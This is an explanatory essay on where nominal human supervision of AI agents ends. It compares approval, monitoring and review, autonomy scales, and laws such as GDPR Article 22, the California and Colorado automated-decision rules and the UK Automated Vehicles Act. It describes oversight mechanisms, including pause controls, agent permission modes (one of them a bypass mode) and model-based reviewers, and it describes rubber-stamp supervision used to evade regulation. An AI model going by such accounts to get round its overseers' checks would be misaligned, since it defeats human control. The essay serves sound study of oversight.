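# Where nominal human supervision of AI agents ends and regulatory duties should begin

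## What counts as supervising an AI agent?

Human supervision of an AI agent means that a person approves, watches or checks what the software does as it carries out a task. Some legal rules require this supervision and others apply only where it is missing, so somebody has to decide what counts. Agents have made that harder to decide because they act quickly, in many steps and often across several computer systems. A person can be called the supervisor but have little chance of stopping a mistake.

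An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces disagreement over the definition back to the 1970s and compares two current company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition focuses on what the customer gets. Anthropic's focuses on where the steps come from, which matters more for supervision because if the software picks them as it goes, nobody has checked them in advance.

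An agent's deployer is the organisation or person that puts it to use, as distinct from the developer that built it. The supervisor is whoever has the job of approving, watching or reviewing the agent's actions.

### How an agent handles a refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop gives it the goal of settling each request under the returns policy, and access to the order database, the payment system and the company's email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent's model uses the goal and the message to plan its steps, which are to find the order, check the delivery date against the thirty-day limit, work out the amount, pay it and tell the customer. The agent first searches the order database and finds that the kettle cost $40 and was part of a $180 order delivered twelve days ago. The model uses that result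 to choose the next action, and the cycle repeats until the agent has sent the payment and emailed the customer.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call the distance between what a person asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can fail when it makes a plan or when it carries one out. The refund agent might plan badly because it misread the returns policy, or it might plan well and then refund the whole $180 order when only the kettle was broken. Early errors also spread. Once the model has settled on $180, the payment, the bookkeeping entry and the email to the customer all repeat the figure.

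### Approval, monitoring and after-the-fact review

Under approval, the agent stops and a person must approve an action before it runs. An employee of the shop sees a box on a screen (refund $180 to this customer, yes or no), perhaps with a link to the order. No money has moved, so a refusal causes only a delay. That protection covers only the actions for which the deployer requires approval. If the agent can send email freely, it may already have promised the customer $180, and refusing the payment does not withdraw that promise.

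Developers require human approval for only some actions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. They found browser agents that ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments, and coding agents that ask before they edit files or run commands.

Monitoring lets the agent proceed while a person watches and can step in. The employee now has a running feed of lookups, payments and messages, and a pause button. But a payment may take only a second or two, so unless she anticipates a wrong amount, pausing will stop only later refunds. The pause button may also be missing or crude. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to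 stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A shop on such a platform would have to halt all refunds to stop a doubtful one, which a junior employee will hesitate to do.

In after-the-fact review, a person checks actions or results after they are complete. On Friday the employee opens the week's refunds, or a sample of them, along with the agent's logs. She can see the whole sequence and its outcome, and nothing is running while she reads. She can correct the agent's instructions for next week and write to the customer to ask for $140 back, but she cannot undo the payment herself.

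How much a supervisor learns depends on what she reads. An agent in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had to compare the movement of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. It used a single fly as a stand-in for the group, and by luck its answer fell within the accepted range, so a supervisor who checked only the final number would have accepted it. She would have seen the shortcut if she had read the full record, but full records are long. The same primer cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

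These arrangements differ mainly in timing, which outsiders can seldom determine. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, of which 37 clearly showed monitoring records, 6 the placement of checkpoints, and 2 the means of recovering from a wrong action. They chose the sample for its technical detail, and undisclosed controls may well exist, so the counts measure disclosure and are weak evidence of practice. Still, a regulator or customer who relies on such documents will often learn that an agent keeps a log without learning where a person could have stopped it.

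Engineers and lawyers have a shorthand for these arrangements. A person who must approve an action before the agent takes it is "in the loop", and a person who monitors the agent is "on the loop". When nobody can affect the agent as it runs, people are "out of the loop". The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, reserves that last phrase for complete autonomy. After-the-fact review fits these terms badly, because Friday's reviewer was out of the loop for every refund on her list but may influence the next batch. Many writers also use "human in the loop" for any arrangement that includes a person. Passi and Singh object that the phrase makes supervision look like a matter of where a person sits in a workflow.

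### Autonomy scales

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much people still have to do. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a well-known later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. Both the TrustX framework and the Agent Index have adopted these levels.

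| Level and user's role | What the user does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The employee handles the claim and has the agent look up the order |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The agent drafts the calculation; the employee edits it and pays |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent runs the case and asks how to treat cracked goods |
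| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The agent does everything but waits for a yes on payments |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log; can only switch the agent off | The agent pays; the employee has a log and an off-switch |

The word "approver" for level 4 can mislead, because a level 1 agent also needs approval before it acts on its own suggestions. At level 4, the agent needs approval only for a set of sensitive actions and obstacles.

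Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can make that decision by choosing a permission mode and can change it in the middle of a session, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. A bypass mode, meant for isolated machines, lets nearly everything run. In recent versions, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so a user who changes nothing begins with a model doing most of the checking. An outsider who knows which product a company has bought therefore knows very little about how the company supervises it.

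The outsider learns more from knowing the level, but still can't tell how well the person performs the role. An employee who opens each order before she clicks and one who clicks yes four hundred times a day without looking are both approvers. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval may carry much the same risk as one that needs none. The level doesn't measure the stakes either. By their definitions, an agent that does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy, though it can do little damage with only a calculator.

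These gaps matter when someone wants to attach legal consequences to a level. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes using its own five levels to help allocate liability, but acknowledges that measuring an agent's autonomy remains an open research problem. It also lists as unanswered the question of how to define a user as being "in charge" of an agent, which a court would want to use the scale to settle.

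### Nominal and effective supervision

Nominal supervision exists on paper but has little chance of stopping a harmful action. Effective supervision comes from someone who has the information, time, skill and authority to stop a harmful action, and who often does. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* (Artzt and deVadoss) calls oversight meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs. Skill is also necessary because a supervisor has to be able to interpret the information to use it.

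The refund agent can lose any one of the four while the employee keeps her title:

- **Information.** The approval box reads "Refund $180?" and omits the price of the kettle. She has nothing to compare the figure with.
- **Time.** The box links to the full order, but 600 requests arrive in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 48 seconds for each, and a proper check takes three minutes.
- **Skill.** She has the order and a quiet afternoon, but nobody has taught her the returns policy or how to read the agent's log. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.
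- **Authority.** She spots the error at once, but only a team leader may hold a payment, and the team leader is at lunch.

In all four cases the shop could truthfully tell a regulator that a named employee supervises every refund. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Passi and Singh report that the systems they observed tend to offer ways to intervene, such as a pause button or a confirmation prompt, but neglect the knowledge a person needs to use them. Part of the cause is that a prompt takes far less work to add than an understandable account of what the agent has done.

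Information, time, skill and authority may not be enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) instead lists causal power (an available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the person knows when to act and how), self-control (she is able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (she wants to avert the risk). Causal power comes close to authority, and epistemic access covers information and much of skill. Fitting intentions are a useful addition. If the shop pays a bonus for every refund cleared, the employee may have all the information, time, skill and authority she needs and still approve the $180 refund. This is why the definition of effective supervision has to include the words "who often does". Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A lack of information, time, skill or authority helps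 to explain why a supervisor fails, but a deployer can provide all four without showing that she stops anything.

### Supervision as a duty and as a trigger

Lawmakers use supervision in two ways that people often confuse. One is to make it a duty, as the EU's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, so a deployer that gives the job to an untrained employee breaks the rule. *Article 14*, also published by the Commission, sets out what those people must be able to do, including overriding the system's output and stopping the system safely.

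A rule can instead use supervision as an applicability trigger, the condition that decides whether a law's duties apply at all. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making do this by covering only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement", according to the wording quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The quoted wording thus requires skill, information and authority. It sets no minimum time, though a reviewer with no time to analyse anything could hardly satisfy it.

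A kettle refund would fall outside these regulations anyway. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote them, explains that the requirements apply when a business uses the technology for significant decisions, which include those about employment, housing, lending and healthcare. If the shop had a second agent that screened job applicants and rejected people by itself, the shop would owe applicants notice and, in some circumstances, a way to opt out. If a recruiter who meets the three-part test made each decision instead, the technology would no longer meet the definition and those duties would no longer apply.

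A shop with an ineffective supervisor breaches a rule that requires supervision. But if a rule imposes duties only when an agent is unsupervised, the same shop avoids those duties as long as its supervisor passes for a real one.

Earlier California drafts had also covered technology that merely helped a person decide. *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that the draft that dropped such technology was expected to cut the cost of the automated-decision rules to businesses by 83%. The narrower definition accounts for only part of that saving, because the same draft also shortened the list of significant decisions and deleted some testing duties. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the projected ten-year cost of the whole package, which includes rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments,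 fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion after the final changes.

A later article in the National Law Review advises businesses that, with enough human involvement, they can use the same tools outside the definition and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities" that come with it. Critics read the text the same way but see this as a flaw. Consumer Watchdog reports that TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns on economic fairness, objected that companies using automated tools to analyse insurance claims could escape the rules by hiring doctors to approve or deny payment.

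## Which legal duties already depend on human involvement, and what involvement counts?

In 1978, French lawmakers barred companies and public bodies from judging a person's behaviour solely on an automated profile. Other jurisdictions have since drawn similar lines using different tests. European data protection law depends on whether a machine decided alone, California's rules on whether it replaced human judgement, and Colorado's on how much its output influenced the decision. One definition in American commercial law depends on whether anybody reviewed the transaction. Road-vehicle law, including Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, draws the line at monitoring. A supervisor who clicks yes to everything an agent proposes may satisfy one of these tests and fail another.

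### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

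An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Other articles require the organisation to disclose that it takes such decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may take these decisions, but its draft kept the word "solely".

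All of these duties depend on that word. In guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018 through their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, EU data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". They rejected a literal reading, which would let an organisation escape the duties by paying someone to click a button on every case. Their example was an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", so the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

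The guidelines cover authority, skill and information, and they also imply a need for time, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in two seconds. They don't specify how often a person must change the result to have an actual influence on it. An employee who agrees with the machine in 98 cases out of 100 may be carefully checking an accurate system or not checking at all.

### The Uber drivers

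In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human review at Uber was more than a token gesture. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Its software flagged suspicious patterns, but the company said that a specialist risk team then investigated and that at least two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. The district court had accepted this account in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

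The appeal judges disagreed. They concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. Uber therefore had to give the drivers information about how the automated decisions worked.

On paper the procedure was better than the refund shop's single employee with a yes-or-no box, but it failed for lack of proof. The court did not rule that review by two employees can never count, and a company with good records of the same procedure might win. Courts in other countries need not follow the ruling. Deployers that rely on human involvement should expect to have to show who the people were and what they did.

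### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

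In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to begin, carry out or end a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. They found that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, and that it significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

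They also thought that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision, or get a useful one from the lender, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

After this ruling, the presence of a person at the end of a process settles less than it seemed to. A loan officer may have the authority to lend and still be carrying out a decision that an algorithm made upstream. Agents have many upstream steps. Suppose the refund shop buys a "returns abuse" score from a vendor, and its agent proposes to refuse every customer who scores above 80. By the time an employee sees the proposed refusal, the vendor's software may have made the decision that matters. (One refused kettle is unlikely to affect anybody significantly enough for Article 22, but a refused mortgage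 would.)

The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as strong. The case before it was easy, since a low score almost always meant refusal. A lender that weighs the score against payslips and an interview can still dispute whether its reliance is strong.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Under the new text, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament wrote into statute roughly what EU regulators had put in guidelines.

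The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing the involvement must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or financial position. A minister can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully, so what counts as meaningful could change without a new Act.

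British organisations can now automate significant decisions in many more circumstances, provided that they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy. The law firm Wiggin points out that strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Looser restrictions give a deployer less reason to pretend that a person is involved, though the safeguards still impose some burden.

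The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, the consultation closed on 29 May, with a final version to follow. In June the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still carried the consultation notice, which said the ICO would withdraw the previous version once the new one was final. The text below therefore comes from the draft, and the ICO may change it.

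Wiggin reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, "a conclusion or outcome". An agent reaches many conclusions before it acts, so this meaning could include one that no supervisor ever saw. An article for employers published by Chambers says the reviewer is expected to be actively and genuinely involved, able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and authorized to change the outcome. This excludes review after the fact. An employee who reads the week's refusals on Friday was not involved in decisions that took effect on Monday, though she may provide one of the safeguards if a customer complains.

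Older ICO guidance on AI gives more detail on what reviewers should do. They should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and not apply it routinely.

In a draft impact assessment, the regulator, the ICO (2026), acknowledged evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers also quotes a warning to recruiters that they will need a wider range of safeguards than the evidence suggests they have.

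### How California narrowed its trigger

California narrowed its wording before making it final. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that processes personal information to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate" it. Technology substantially facilitated a decision if it supplied a key factor, such as a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor. The draft would have covered an employer whose recruiter relied mainly on an automated ranking, even if the recruiter made every decision herself.

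Business groups wanted California's rules to depend on whether a human was involved. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the statute allowed an opt-out only for significant decisions made without human involvement. Other commenters feared that the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) would cover spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The California Privacy Protection Agency issued modified text on 9 May 2025. The version that state lawyers approved that September covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making.

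The word "substantially" adds very little to the final text, since the definition that Faegre Drinker quotes depends only on whether a person was involved. A tool that does nearly all the work is therefore outside the rules if a qualified person does the rest. Whether a person counts as involved depends on the three-part test of skill, review and authority, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) also sets out in *A view from DC*. The reviewer must meet all three parts and be free to act on her own analysis.

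This is close to the European guidelines in substance, but has firmer legal footing because it is in the regulation itself. The definition also has no exception for AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency had deleted the term "AI", and one commenter worried that companies might use that label for their algorithms to escape the definition. The agency replied that "any technology" includes AI.

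Businesses covered by California's rules must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, but Zweifel-Keegan explains that they can instead offer an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. A company can therefore avoid the duties by involving a qualified person before the decision is made, or meet part of them by having one hear appeals afterwards. The rules bind only businesses that meet a threshold in the state's privacy law, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, so small companies may not be covered. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but their duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027.

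### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's new law takes effect on the same day but has a different kind of trigger. The state's first AI Act, passed in 2024, covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. Despite the name, this was a low bar, because the system only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it, according to an analysis on Mondaq. That Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, but a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

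The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about matters such as employment, housing, lending, insurance or healthcare. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. Legislators did not change this test from the bill as introduced.

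Colorado's trigger depends on what the machine contributes to a decision, so a deployer cannot escape it just by adding a qualified person. If a trained recruiter reads every application and also gives real weight to an automated ranking, her employer is outside California's rules but may well be covered by Colorado's. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's. SIFMA (2026), a securities-industry association, asked the state to adopt a human-involvement standard.

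It partly got one through the detailed rules. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on two possible standards:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | Its impact is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It is not a substantial factor, for instance because independent information played a significantly larger role |
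| Evidence that helps the deployer | The person recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it | The person reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on it |

Under either standard, the state presumes material influence if the output is about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it (or it screened what she saw), and the decision matches it. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips observes that the presumption applies if a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The employer must then produce evidence to rebut it.

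Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to argue that their tools fall outside the law. The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The chamber welcomed the choice but wants the state to drop the part of the presumption that depends on the decision matching the output. Crenshaw argues that this part "conflates correlation with causation", because it also covers a reviewer who reaches the machine's answer on independent grounds.

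The objection is right that agreement proves little, since a good reviewer and an accurate tool will agree most of the time. But the employer is the one that knows how its recruiter worked, and the presumption gives it a reason to keep and produce records. Without the presumption, the state would have to prove what influenced a recruiter who can always say she made up her own mind.

The interim draft may still change. The department held its hearing on 26 October, and final rules are due by the start of 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

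The Act also lets a person who suffers an adverse outcome request "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not "default to the system output".

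That last condition concerns how the reviewer behaves, while most of the others concern what she has. It comes closest to addressing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Crenshaw objects that the draft rules go beyond the Act, which he says requires only a trained person who can override the decision. He omits the Act's provisions on primary evidence and its ban on defaulting to the output.

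Colorado's older privacy rules go further and give nominal supervision its own legal category. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish solely automated, human reviewed and human involved processing. Processing is human involved only if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change or influence the outcome. If a person looks at the output without meeting that standard, the processing is only human reviewed. People can opt out of profiling for significant decisions if it is solely automated or human reviewed, but a company may refuse the opt-out if it is human involved.

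### State laws that require a person

Some states require human involvement by law. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, allows only licensed professionals competent in the clinical issues to decide medical necessity in health insurance. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

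These laws partly address TechEquity's worry about insurers that hire doctors to sign off on automated denials. Using such a doctor might exempt the insurer from California's privacy rules, but SB 1120 still requires the doctor to consider the patient's case. An insurer whose doctors sign without reading the file is breaking the law, though someone still has to discover that they didn't read it. The EU AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems has the same structure.

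California's legislature tried to extend the approach to employment with SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers that relied primarily on software would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

### Two contrasts from commerce

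Lawyers drafting rules for electronic commerce asked whether a contract could be valid if no person had looked at it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an automated transaction as one in which the acts or records of one or both parties "are not reviewed by an individual in the ordinary course". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly defines an electronic agent as one that acts without a person's review or action at the time.

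The label brings few burdens. It mainly confirms that software can form a binding contract even if nobody on the shop's side knew about it. It also gives some protection to a customer who makes a mistake, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the software gave them no chance to correct it. Because so little depends on the label, the drafters had no need to specify what a reviewer must understand or be able to change. However, "in the ordinary course" refers to usual practice, so an occasional spot check would not turn an automated process into a reviewed one.

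EU financial law is stricter. The MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". An implementing regulation adds that intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system uses preset parameters to make decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. Firms that trade this way must test their systems, set trading limits and notify their regulator.

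A firm may still fall within the definition when a trader is active at one stage, because software may be deciding at another. This wording suits agents better than the others do, because an agent works through a chain of steps and a test applied to each stage does not require anyone to identify a single moment when "the decision" occurred.

### The refund agent with a reviewer who always says yes

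Suppose the employee who supervises the refund agent knows the returns policy and has the authority to refuse any payment. Each box on her screen shows the agent's proposal (pay a certain amount, or refuse), a one-line reason and a link to the order. For six months she has approved every proposal in about three seconds, without ever opening a link.

The table applies each test to her clicks and leaves aside, for the moment, whether the rule covers refunds at all.

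| Rule | Does it treat the decision as automated? | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes. She does not consider the relevant data and has no actual influence on the result | Very little |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Almost certainly | The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, and the ICO may revise its draft guidance |
| California | Probably. She has the knowledge and authority but does not analyse the output or anything else | The rules set no minimum time, and the shop may argue that a simple claim needs only a glance |
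| Colorado | Yes, in that the agent's output materially influences the result | Little for her, more for a reviewer who checks some of the evidence |
| US electronic transactions law | Unclear | She looks at each record, and the definition has no standard for how well |
| EU algorithmic trading law, by analogy | Yes. The agent decides at the stage where it generates the proposal | A careful reviewer might not change the answer |

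In Colorado, the presumption applies when the decision-maker "reviewed" the output. The shop could argue that she did not review it if she never really read the box, but that argument should fail. The presumption exists to help the state show that the output influenced the outcome, and the state doesn't need that help when the proposal became the outcome.

Her clicks are also easy to prove because the payment system will have a timestamp for each box and each yes. A regulator can see six months of three-second approvals with no refusals. Training records and a written policy would do little to counter that evidence. They would have helped Uber, which could not show who its reviewers were, but this shop's records already show exactly what its reviewer did.

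The answer is harder if a more careful reviewer opens the order for one proposal in ten, chosen by instinct, and changes a few of those proposals. The European, British and California tests apply to each decision separately, so a person could be involved in the refund she checked but not in the other nine. Her employer might argue that she exercised judgement in choosing which orders to open. No ruling or guideline discussed here settles whether skimming ten proposals to choose one to check counts as involvement in all ten.

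Most of these rules don't affect the kettle case. A wrongly refused $40 refund would rarely affect a customer significantly enough for the GDPR or the UK rules to apply. California's list of significant decisions doesn't include ordinary refunds, and Colorado excludes low-stakes, routine decisions that don't affect access to housing, work or its other listed fields. Only the electronic transactions definition can apply to a purchase of any size, and it is the one that leaves her status unclear.

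She might bring the same habits to supervising the shop's other agent, which screens job applicants. If the shop recruits in the EU, it needs one of the three permitted grounds for each automated rejection. In Britain, it must give applicants a way to challenge the result. In California, if the shop is large enough, it must notify applicants before using the tool and usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal. In Colorado, it must describe the agent's role within thirty days of a rejection, and the rejected applicant can ask for a review by someone who does not default to the agent's answer. Her habits would disqualify her from doing that review.

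## How did road-vehicle law place its line at monitoring?

European, British and California rules on automated decisions depend largely on what a person did before a decision took effect. A moving car leaves no time for such a review, so British lawmakers based their line on whether someone must monitor the road. A car that is safe only while somebody watches is assisting its driver, while one that is safe with nobody watching can count as driving itself. The law sets out this distinction in unusual detail, but its central provisions are not yet in force.

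### The industry's levels

Engineers supplied much of the law's vocabulary through SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard that ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the system performs the complete driving task, including watching the road. The person in the driving seat need not watch, but must take over when the system asks. At level 4, the system can bring the car to a stable stop if nobody responds.

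These levels describe how a system should work but do not specify who is responsible for a speeding offence or a crash. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes in the law, studied that question for the UK government. Their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), proposed a legal test that matches none of SAE's levels. Parliament enacted a version of that test in 2024.

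### Section 1, clause by clause

Section 1 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a "self-driving test" with two parts. Whoever designed or adapted the vehicle must have meant one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so "safely and legally" with that feature.

A feature is a combination of mechanical or electronic operations that the vehicle's equipment performs. One car may have a feature for motorways and another for car parks, according to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The test applies to each feature in the places and conditions where it is meant to work, so a car might pass only on a motorway in daylight.

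The definition of autonomous travel also has two parts. Equipment, rather than an individual, must control the vehicle's motion, and no individual may be monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A passenger looking out of the window is not monitoring in this sense, nor is a controller tracking the locations of a fleet of taxis.

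"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State for Transport decides what is acceptable, guided by a published statement of safety principles.

The self-driving test concerns whether a vehicle is capable of travelling safely with no one monitoring it. A car with that capability still has it when a nervous owner watches the road, ready to grab the wheel. The definition of autonomous travel, read alone, would mean only that the car was not travelling autonomously at that moment. The UK government confirms this reading in its notes, which state that a vehicle that requires a person to monitor it for safety or legality is not capable of travelling autonomously. An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, put the same idea more directly by defining a vehicle as driving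 itself when an individual is not controlling it and does not need to monitor it.

### Which parts are in force

Nobody can yet apply the test to a real vehicle. In the official text of the Act, current to 12 June 2026, none of Part 1 is in force, including section 1 and the power to authorise vehicles. Even once it is in force, the minister may not authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in June 2026, and the consultation on it closed on 9 September. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

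Most of Part 5, which creates permits for driverless taxi and bus services, started on 15 May 2026. It uses section 1's definition of autonomous travel but also covers vehicles on trial, so a permit does not show that a vehicle has passed the self-driving test. Companies have been testing vehicles in London, aiming to carry passengers this year. As of October, no fully autonomous passenger service had started anywhere in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). From 7 January 2027, sellers may not market a car to the British public as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains.

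### The problem of passivity

The Law Commissions started with what they called the "problem of passivity", the finding that people are worse at watching a task than at doing it. A driver whose eyes and mind have left the road has little ability to respond to an imminent collision. The Commissions concluded that the law should not make unrealistic demands on people's ability to notice things when their attention is elsewhere.

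They accepted that automation improves by degrees and that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. They still wanted a sharp legal line, because "humans either pay attention or they do not". A car that tells its driver she may look away cannot also rely on her to spot a hazard. And once the law has told her the same thing, it cannot fairly blame her for missing one. (Under the Act she becomes a "user-in-charge", with immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives.)

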